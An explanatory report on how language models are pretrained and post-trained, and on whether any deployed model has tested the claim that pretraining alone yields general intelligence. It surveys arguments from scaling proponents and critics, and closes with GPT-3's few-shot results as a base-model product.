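# Whether Any Deployed Frontier Model Tested the Claim That Pretraining Alone Suffices

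## How a language model is pretrained and what is added before release

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the network, which means training it to predict text from a very large collection. They then add more training, prompts and software before release. Some defenders of scaling, the practice of training ever larger networks on ever more data, held that pretraining alone would produce general intelligence. Almost every leading model available has also had these additions, so whether anyone has tested that claim depends partly on what the additions are.

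### Predicting the next token

Tokens are pieces of text, such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI used a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights, and pretrained them on trillions of tokens of text.

During pretraining, the network processes a passage and, at each position, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program measures the probability given to the token that actually came next, then adjusts every weight slightly to increase it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. The resulting network is called a base model.

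The usual score for a base model is its log-perplexity, which also goes by the names pretraining loss and cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and the sum runs over all of them. A lower loss is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", gives "like" 0.25 after "I really", and gives "chocolate" 0.01 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.91, 1.39 and 4.61, and their average, 3.30, is the loss.

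Taking e to the power −L converts the loss back into a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. For the chocolate sentence this is 3.7%, well below the ordinary average of 9.3%, because very low probabilities reduce a geometric mean more than an ordinary average.

OpenAI published losses for its base models in November 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. The table converts these losses and includes a blind guesser for comparison.

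| Model | Log-perplexity L | Geometric mean probability per token | Perplexity (e^L) | Bits per token (L / ln 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal guess over 201,088 tokens | 12.2 | 0.0005% | 201,088 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| Later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 | 1.10 |

Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. The last column gives the space an ideal compression program would need to encode the text using those predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) relies on this link between prediction and compression when it treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

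Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own codebase that it had held out of training. Code is full of closing brackets and repeated variable names, which are easy to guess, so an average probability near one half is more plausible here than it would be for ordinary prose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different tokenizers and data sets also give different scores. A loss of 0.76 on this sample therefore can't be compared with another company's loss on other text.

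Loss is a property of the base model only and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Researchers count the tasks a model solves with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, rather than with loss. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). This method fits a capability C to each model, and a difficulty D and slope α to each benchmark, so that the expected result is σ(α[C − D]), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The units are arbitrary, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives the two fixed points of the scale as 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

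### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text, and a question has many plausible continuations. Given only "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Spain? What is the capital of Portugal?", because such questions often appear on quiz sheets. It might just as well produce "Paris" or a paragraph of a geography lesson. The model is working correctly in each case. It may well have learned that Paris is the capital, but the prompt does little to make that answer the most likely next token.

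Few-shot prompting can get a pretrained model to answer a question by putting a few solved examples before it, as in "Italy: Rome. Japan: Tokyo. Kenya: Nairobi. France:". The pattern makes "Paris" by far the most likely continuation. For a mathematics problem, the examples would be other problems with worked solutions, and the model would continue with its own solution in the same format. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the weights, so the old behaviour returns if the user deletes the examples. It is one form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, by sampling many outputs or by light training.

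### Further training

Developers keep training a model after pretraining because most users don't want to write lists of examples, and because few-shot prompting may not bring out abilities the developers want. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage in *Olmo 3*. They also released the data and intermediate weights along with the finished models.

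**Mid-training** comes first. It is still next-token prediction, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text with a lot of mathematics, code and worked solutions. The term is recent and has no standard definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, reportedly, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 100 billion, about a sixtieth as many, before a further stage of training on long documents.

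Olmo 3's developers included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later training. They still call the result Olmo 3 Base, although it does not quite fit the strict definition of a base model, which is a network that has not yet been trained to follow instructions or solve tasks. A model with "base" in its name may therefore have already been trained on many worked answers.

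Post-training begins with **instruction tuning**, also called supervised fine-tuning, and includes all later stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which runs a small model from the earlier Olmo 2 family through all the stages, lists the training objective for each. Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy objective as pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. The model learns to predict good answers to requests, so it now responds to a bare question with an answer instead of more questions.

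The answers can come from people or from other models. Training a model to copy another model's outputs is called distillation, and developers disagree about it. Microsoft AI (2026) avoided it when building its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, on the principle that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses human judgements of the language model's outputs in place of example answers. The language model generates several outputs for one request, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The training program then adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training uses a score for the whole output rather than a correct next token to imitate.

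The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They also preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size that had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. The raters judged how well an output served the request, not how hard a problem the model could solve.

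At the same stage, Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains the model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** uses tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding task with tests. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times and the program compares the attempts. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every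 token in the wrong ones less likely, usually with a small penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

If all eight attempts fail, each attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This form of RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason researchers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

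RLVR today mostly produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. The marking program checks only the answer, so ways of working that tend to lead to right answers become more common. Training runs can be long. Microsoft AI designed its training for MAI-Thinking-1 so that the model would keep improving over many thousands of training steps.

Training teaches a model to reason at length, but a setting controls how much it reasons in a given run. Epoch AI's data include several runs of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all with the same weights, on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition. The model solved 22% of the problems without extended reasoning, 47% with an allowance of 16,000 tokens for it, and 58% with 64,000.

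The order of the stages is a convention. Ettinger and colleagues also made Olmo 3 RL-Zero by applying RLVR directly to Olmo 3 Base, with no instruction tuning in between. For the main 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, base training took about 47 of the 56 days on the computing cluster, including about a day and a half of mid-training, and post-training took about nine. Those are calendar days for one open model, and companies that run far more reinforcement learning may divide their time quite differently.

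### The harness

A finished model still only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to search the web or run a program, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from there. The harness can also save notes to a file and load them hours later, or run the model ten times on a task and keep the attempt that passes the tests.

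These additions do not change the model's weights, but a model can be trained to use them. OpenAI trained its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to work out when and how to use tools, so their skill at using a search engine is in the weights even though the search engine itself is outside the model.

According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness applies it. Much of the argument over pretraining is about whether this account is right.

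### What could count as "alone"

The additions differ in two ways that bear on the word "alone": whether they change the weights, and whether they keep to next-token prediction.

| Addition | Changes the weights? | Still next-token prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-training | Yes | Yes, on selected text |
| Instruction tuning | Yes | Yes, on the answers only |
| RLHF | Yes | No |
| RLVR | Yes | No |
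| Few-shot prompting | No | No training takes place |
| Harness | No | No training takes place |

A base model with five solved problems in its input has had no training beyond pretraining, but a person chose the problems and wrote out the solutions. This model tests the claim if "alone" means that only pretraining has set the weights, even with a calculator and a search engine attached, but not if "alone" means that the network receives only the question and has no tools. People disagree about mid-training for a different reason. It changes the weights by the same method as pretraining, but on text that developers chose for the skills they wanted.

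## What was claimed for pretraining, and four answers on whether it was tested

People who disagree about whether anyone tested pretraining alone often disagree first about what the claim was. Between 2020 and 2023, defenders of scaling made several claims, some much bolder than others. They hedged these claims more than a reader would guess from later arguments.

### From predicting text to reasoning

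Soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen gave an early and detailed defence of the strong scaling hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). This hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can keep training larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind. It holds that people still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, as if copying a mammal's brain one module at a time, and that scale only makes each piece work better.

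The strong hypothesis doesn't mention text, but Branwen gave a separate argument for text, which he called the pretraining thesis. People write about causes, physical objects, history and other people's motives, so a model must take account of all these to predict their writing very well. It learns the easy regularities first, which leaves only the hard ones. Branwen described the stages of this learning in bits per character, a loss like the previous section's bits per token, but averaged over characters.

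| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Nothing: every character is an equal guess |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
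| About 0.7 | Everything a person uses to guess the next character |

The later stages barely change the loss. One of Branwen's examples is a sentence about a woman, Janelle, who ate ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" wastes one bit. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning the pronoun perfectly lowers the loss by only 0.014 bits per character. Rarer mistakes, such as describing someone as alive and then as dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the small gap remaining between a good model and a human reader contains most of what people call intelligence.

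Branwen thought that memorising would help a network close the gap only up to a point. Early in training, a network can lower its loss more quickly by storing individual sums than by learning to add. But the internet contains far more sums than any network can store, so with enough data the most compact way to predict them all is to learn addition. He explained few-shot prompting the same way. Text contains so many slightly different tasks that a network does better by learning to pick up a task from examples than by learning each one separately.

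Branwen wrote that if a model ever predicted text as well as a person, it could replace people in any text-writing job. The pretraining thesis had always felt to him like a magic trick. Plenty of methods solve every problem in theory but would need an impossibly large computer in practice, and pretraining might have needed more text than exists. GPT-3 persuaded him because its loss kept falling at the rate predicted from smaller models. He still answered "I don't know" when he asked himself what a larger model would be able to do.

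Branwen's own figures also make it hard to tell when the condition has been met. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and wrote that GPT-3 had halved it. But the first number is a base-2 logarithm, while the second comes from a formula in the GPT-3 paper that uses natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 3.3 to about 2.5 bits per token. English tokens average about four characters, so 2.5 bits per token is roughly 0.6 bits per character, slightly better than the human figure of 0.7. Yet GPT-3 plainly did not understand everything a human reader does. Most likely, the human figure isn't comparable, because such estimates come from asking people to guess upcoming letters, which they don't practise. We therefore can't use a loss threshold based on human guessing to decide when the thesis has been tested.

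### The enthusiast's argument and its weak step

A year later the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, restated the case as "the enthusiast's argument". It concerns AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which roughly means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and it has four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data, with no new ideas required.
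2. It could keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. Language modelling is "AGI-complete", so a model that captured every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable reduction in loss makes the model noticeably smarter.

To illustrate step 3, nost asked whether the reader could write a textbook on étale cohomology, an advanced branch of mathematics, or play every part in a debate between the world's leading economists. Anyone who can't do these things will predict some text less accurately than is possible. Although a sceptic, nost accepted the first three steps in the draft and rejected only the fourth.

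The disagreement is about how quickly models get smarter as computing power increases. If a model needs ten times more computing power to become noticeably smarter, someone will pay for it. If it needs 10^100 times more, the first three steps can all be true without implying anything about the models people will build. The abilities that matter might also depend on a final reduction in loss too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Branwen's point about the last bits would then count against him, because the deepest abilities may arrive too late to matter. Enthusiasts supported step 4 mainly by pointing out that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, but nost thought larger models mostly made existing abilities more reliable and easier to reach. The post was an unfinished draft, and by the time it appeared nost no longer endorsed all of it.

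Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a network trained to imitate people might surpass them. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who wrote the text. A network that had learned how people's characteristics lead to their behaviour could then extrapolate to a person who doesn't exist. If asked what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, it might answer better than anyone whose writing it had trained on.

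Sutskever said this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". No text by a superhuman writer exists, so pretraining never rewards a network for predicting one correctly. Extrapolation to such a writer has to come from how the network generalises, which the loss on ordinary text doesn't measure directly.

### Four claims of different strength

These arguments contain at least four separate claims, and different evidence would count against each.

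| Claim | In full | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss claim | Loss keeps falling as pretraining grows | Much larger pretraining runs that leave the loss flat |
| Latent-ability claim | The abilities are already present in the base model | Post-trained models that solve problems their base models cannot solve under any prompting or sampling |
| Standalone claim | A prompted base model is itself a general intelligence | A very large, well-prompted base model that fails at ordinary intellectual work |
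| Compute claim | Scaling any suitable training, including reinforcement learning, is enough | A standstill in spite of more of every kind of training |

The loss claim has the most explicit support. It is the first step of the enthusiast's argument, and OpenAI's researchers have stated it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes quoting the team behind that model, includes the remark that developers can predict the test loss, followed immediately by "Lower test loss means greater intelligence". The second remark goes well beyond the first, because being able to predict the loss doesn't let anyone predict which abilities will come with it. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That is a trend over time, though, and Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute. Until someone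 publishes that chart, outsiders can't separate the effect of scale from that of better methods and data.

nost states the latent-ability claim most clearly, writing that prompting tends to "vastly underestimate" what a language model knows how to do. A model trained on the writing of thousands of people has to imitate their ignorance as well as their knowledge. Much of its task is to predict and reproduce the mistakes the current writer would make. A wrong answer might therefore mean that the model predicted the writer would get it wrong. Branwen's account of addition, in which the network learns the method during pretraining whether or not anyone ever asks it to add, supports the same claim.

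The claim that pretraining alone suffices is much harder to find. Branwen asked whether GPT was part of AGI and answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." He wondered whether a far larger model would become the backbone of an agent that also learned by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, and the answer in an editorial note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes." Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that the existing approach would go very far but was quite likely "not quite going to be the AGI form factor". He expected its successor to combine several older ideas. According to nost, many people on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common subject, were seriously worried that the first superhuman AGI would be a GPT-like model, which is weaker than claiming that it would be.

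Sutskever came closest to stating the claim outright, though in hindsight. He told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that an earlier way of thinking amounted to "Pre-training gives AGI". More pretraining made a model better at nearly everything at once, so it looked like a direct route to generality. But he was explaining how the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" had shaped the field, and he named nobody who had believed the claim. He also thought the two terms had overshot the target, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go.

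Step 3 of the enthusiast's argument and Branwen's passage on a model that predicts text as well as a person both imply the standalone claim for an ideal predictor. None of Branwen, nost or Sutskever forecast that an affordable base model would be a general intelligence with nothing added. People who attribute that forecast to "the scaling hypothesis" have usually combined the claim about an ideal predictor with the claim about loss, and left out step 4 of the enthusiast's argument.

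The compute claim has good support in the same writings. Branwen's strong hypothesis covers networks of any kind, and his evidence for it includes AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning to play Go. He described OpenAI's bet as simple reinforcement learning algorithms on top of large, simple networks. So at least one prominent defender already thought of reinforcement learning as part of scaling in 2020.

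### No one released the model that would settle it

One answer is that nobody has tested whether pretraining alone suffices, because no company released a pure base model at the scale in question. None of the writers discussed so far explicitly defends this answer, but their arguments provide most of the support it needs.

The public evidence about leading models comes almost entirely from versions with post-training, so their successes and failures might come from either pretraining or post-training. In 2025 Sutskever suggested, as the more whimsical of two explanations, that reinforcement learning makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", so that they fail at basic things. He described a model that fixes a programming bug by introducing a second one and then, when the user complains, brings back the first. If post-training can cause mistakes like this, critics can't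 use them as evidence against pretraining.

This is a good reason to be careful with arguments from product failures, but the answer has two weaknesses. First, developers start post-training from a base model, so they could have run the test in private on models that outsiders lack. The answer is therefore stronger as a statement about published evidence than about what anyone knows. Second, the phrase "at the scale in question" is vague. GPT-3 was a pure base model that outsiders could use, and it was not a general intelligence. Someone who says that the real test needs a larger model has to say how much larger, because otherwise any failure can be blamed on the model being too small. Branwen never named a size at which general intelligence would arrive.

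### The laboratories had to add other methods

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that pretraining was tested and failed. In February 2025, he wrote in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* (Marcus, 2025) that he had been saying for nearly three years that adding data and parameters would eventually stop yielding gains and would not cure hallucinations, the confident false statements that models produce. He also argued that scaling laws are only patterns in past data and, unlike laws of physics, may stop holding. Six days later, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he concluded that pure scaling "has failed to produce AGI" after investors had put roughly half a trillion dollars into the idea.

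The best evidence for this answer is what the companies did. They had the money, computers and incentive to keep enlarging their base models if that was enough, but they turned to reasoning models instead. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus describes these models as the latest attempts to rescue language models from their inherent limitations. He points out that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, conceded the point on "pure pretraining scaling" in late 2024 and suggested that a new scaling law might hold for inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. Writers friendlier to scaling give a similar account of the period. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's loss figures, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Sutskever told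 Patel that the field had moved from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

Companies' choices show which method they thought gave the best return, which isn't quite the same as showing that pretraining could never be enough. A company will switch to reinforcement learning if it gives twice the improvement per dollar, even if pretraining would eventually have reached the same result at ten times the cost. Sutskever gave another practical reason for switching, the finite supply of human text. A defender of the claim that pretraining alone suffices can say that it ran short of data before it could succeed, but would then be conceding a lot to Marcus, because Branwen had worried that pretraining might need more text than exists.

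Marcus's definition of pure scaling also changes between pieces. *CONFIRMED* defines scaling as adding data and computing power without "fundamental architectural changes". Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks might count as scaling under this definition, since it can use the same network as pretraining. It doesn't obviously count under the definition based on data and parameters, and it clearly doesn't count as "pure pretraining scaling". Marcus's case is strongest against that last version. It shows that by 2025 larger base models had not produced general intelligence and that companies had stopped relying on them alone.

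### Post-training harnesses what pretraining built

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same additions. In November 2026 he wrote that modern AI can seem from a distance like ordinary software, with many techniques that each aim at a particular ability. In his view, those techniques are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, the defenders of pretraining were right in substance, because the later stages mostly direct intelligence that pretraining created.

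A good argument for this answer is that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks depends on pretraining. It teaches a model nothing about a problem the model never solves, as the previous section explained, and a network with random weights will practically never write a correct proof by chance. Pretraining gets the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. Branwen made a similar point when he borrowed the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison with a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top.

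But the disputed claim is that pretraining suffices, and the argument shows only that it is necessary. The word "mostly" also allows for post-training to create some ability, and Pachocki doesn't specify how much. His answer supports the latent-ability claim, though perhaps only for the abilities that matter most to him. It doesn't support the standalone claim, because a base model that needs other methods to harness its intelligence can't do the work by itself.

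Pachocki also proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a common measure for safety limits, which makes most sense if intelligence comes mainly from pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubts that loss is a good basis for a limit, and he says the reinforcement learning stage "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. Their choice of verbs is weak evidence for either side, because each man's wording suits his position on the proposal and because two well-informed senior scientists describe the same stage of training in incompatible terms.

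### Defenders meant compute in general

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that the hypothesis was ever about predicting text. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held the view from his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said the document did not single out language models, which were then one of several lines of research, alongside robotics and game-playing systems.

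According to Amodei, clever new techniques matter little, and about seven things matter a lot. They include the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. Two others concern numerical stability. The remaining one is an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting the next token or pursuing a goal by reinforcement learning, whether the reward comes from a correct answer in mathematics or from human preferences. On this view, the companies that added reinforcement learning were still following the hypothesis. Amodei reported that, on a wide variety of tasks, performance now improves with more reinforcement learning in the same regular way that it did with more pretraining.

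Amodei's account of his own opinions nine years earlier deserves some suspicion. He recalled describing the document to Patel in their previous interview, three years before. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the later interview, concludes that his account isn't "a retcon" (a history rewritten to fit later events). Branwen's essay is better evidence, because he published it in 2020 and it already treats game-playing systems as examples of scaling.

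It is unclear whether reinforcement learning is a continuation of pretraining. Patel objected that companies were building special practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, and that a system with a human-like ability to learn wouldn't need them. Amodei replied that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. GPT-2 could continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough linear regression, although it had never been trained on that exact task. He expects reinforcement learning to begin to generalise too, as companies move from mathematics contests to a wide range of tasks.

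Sutskever said in a 2025 interview that nobody had to think hard about which data to use in pretraining, because they used all of it. In reinforcement learning, people must choose the tasks, and he suspects they draw on the benchmarks where they want a new model to do well. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but then has a less successful career than a talented friend who practised for 100. If he is right, a model's success after reinforcement learning partly reflects which tasks people chose, so it is weaker evidence for scale alone.

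Amodei's answer defends his own position well, but it doesn't help anyone who said text prediction would be enough. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost any new training stage can count as another scalable objective. The compute claim would fail only if progress stopped even as everything was scaled up, or if progress came to depend on a new idea that Amodei's list doesn't cover.

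### Where the answers part

People who give different answers often agree on how companies trained their models but disagree about, among other things, what counts as a test. nost argued that prompting a base model, the natural way to test it, is a bad way to find out what it can do. Food at the end of a maze gives a mouse a reason to show what it has learned, but a base model has no comparable reason to give the right answer. It may misinterpret the task, which makes its score too low. Larger models are better at inferring the intended task, so scale can also seem to add more skill than it does. And if a researcher tries dozens of prompts and keeps the best, the score partly reflects the researcher's work.

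To show how large the problem could be, nost used the GPT-3 paper. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompted scores showed, or most of its extra size had added very little. At first nost wrote that no one knew which, but withdrew this in a later note because a March 2021 paper had described P-tuning, which finds a good prompt through training instead of having a person write one. With P-tuning, GPT models performed about as well as BERT models of similar size, although nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

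The most trusted way to test the claim that pretraining alone suffices is to train the model a little on the task, but the word "alone" seems to rule out further training. Testers therefore have to either accept a noisy measurement or allow some training and then argue that it added nothing.

That argument depends on whether post-training adds ability or reveals ability the model already has. Kaplan's "teaches" suggests that it adds ability. Raschka's view that post-training gives a model access to its knowledge suggests that it reveals ability. So does Lu's statement in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) that pretraining teaches general capacities while post-training "elicits targeted behavior". Lu's examples of elicited behavior include reasoning through mathematics problems, although he also lists broad reasoning among the things that pretraining teaches. The second view had some experimental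 support in 2021, as researchers had found that they could get the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only a network's bias terms, a small share of its weights. In nost's interpretation, this merely raises or lowers the prominence of patterns that the model already recognises. The finding may not carry over to the thousands of reinforcement learning steps that companies now run, because it came from much lighter training.

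The two descriptions also overlap. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, and after post-training it solves it nearly every time. The base model already had the ability in the sense that it could produce a solution. But a user who couldn't tell the one good attempt from the 999 bad ones couldn't benefit from it, so for that user post-training created the ability.

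The remaining disagreement is about what to hold fixed in a comparison. Testing the standalone claim would mean comparing a base model with its own post-trained version. Marcus's argument from company behaviour compares spending the same budget on a larger base model or on reinforcement learning. To support Pachocki, an experimenter would apply the same post-training to weaker and stronger base models and see how much of the final difference came from the base. Amodei thinks the total amount of training matters more than how developers divide it. Each comparison could come out as its supporters expect without contradicting the others.

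Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast reasoning models with downloadable weights improved when the quality of pretraining is held fixed. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. So roughly half of the progress continued without any improvement in the base model's predictions. That is a large share to come from methods that only harness what pretraining built, but the estimate doesn't distinguish better harnessing from new abilities, since either would raise the scores. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to the closed models of the leading companies.

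## The deployed models that came closest to pretraining alone

The argument that nobody has tested pretraining alone depends on the premise that every leading model available to outsiders has had something added to its pretraining. This is nearly true. The main exception is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered as a plain base model before it had any other language model to sell. A few later models came close, but most either reached very few people or had some post-training.

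A deployed model is a model its developer offers to outsiders for their own tasks, either as a service or as downloadable weights. A model that a company shares only with a few chosen researchers doesn't qualify. A frontier model is among the strongest general-purpose models of its time.

The second definition is hard to apply to base models because people usually judge strength by benchmark scores, and most of those scores are for finished products. A base model from the world's largest pretraining run could still rank poorly because it might respond to a question by writing another question instead of answering it. For this report, the size of the pretraining run matters more than the ranking, so a model can be good evidence about pretraining without being a frontier model in the usual sense.

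### GPT-3 as a product

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened a private beta of its API, which let customers' programs send text to a model and receive a continuation (OpenAI, 2020). The API ran models with weights from the GPT-3 family. Customers specified a task by including a few examples of the desired output in the text. They could also train a model further on their own examples, but the standard product had no instruction tuning or RLHF.

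Early testers used GPT-3 to write business memos, blog posts, tweets and computer code, according to *Generation Text*, a news item from the time. Nine months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. GPT-3 was also clearly at the frontier, with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its weights for every token.

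*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, is the best record of what the model could do with prompting alone. Without changing the model's weights, they tested it with only an instruction, with an instruction and one example, and with as many examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100.

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
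| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Word analogies from an American college entrance test | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

With many examples, GPT-3's TriviaQA score matched or beat that of every model trained specially for the task that also had to answer from memory. On the analogies, the average college applicant scored 57%. The results on inserted symbols are perhaps the most interesting. Hardly anyone writes "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" on the internet, so GPT-3 seems to have learned from the examples in the prompt to do a task it couldn't otherwise do. It couldn't reverse words, however many examples it had. One likely reason is that its tokens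 covered chunks of words, so it didn't receive the letters individually.

Branwen argued that a network with enough data will learn to add. With many examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit problems right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so memory can explain very little of the score. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which looks like a calculation error rather than a failure of recall. Branwen was right that the model had formed some method, but it failed on about three-quarters of four-digit additions, so it wasn't the method children learn at school.

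GPT-3 could also write short news stories that people could barely tell from real ones. About 80 Americans read articles of around 200 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written each. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On deliberately bad articles from a much smaller model, they were right 86% of the time. GPT-3 needed three real news articles in its prompt to do this. Without them, it often treated a headline as a tweet and wrote a string of replies.

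But in longer texts, GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and sometimes became incoherent. Even when given many examples, it did little better than chance at deciding whether one sentence implied another, or whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It also struggled with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture was part of the problem, because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and comparing two sentences may be easier for a network that uses context from both directions.

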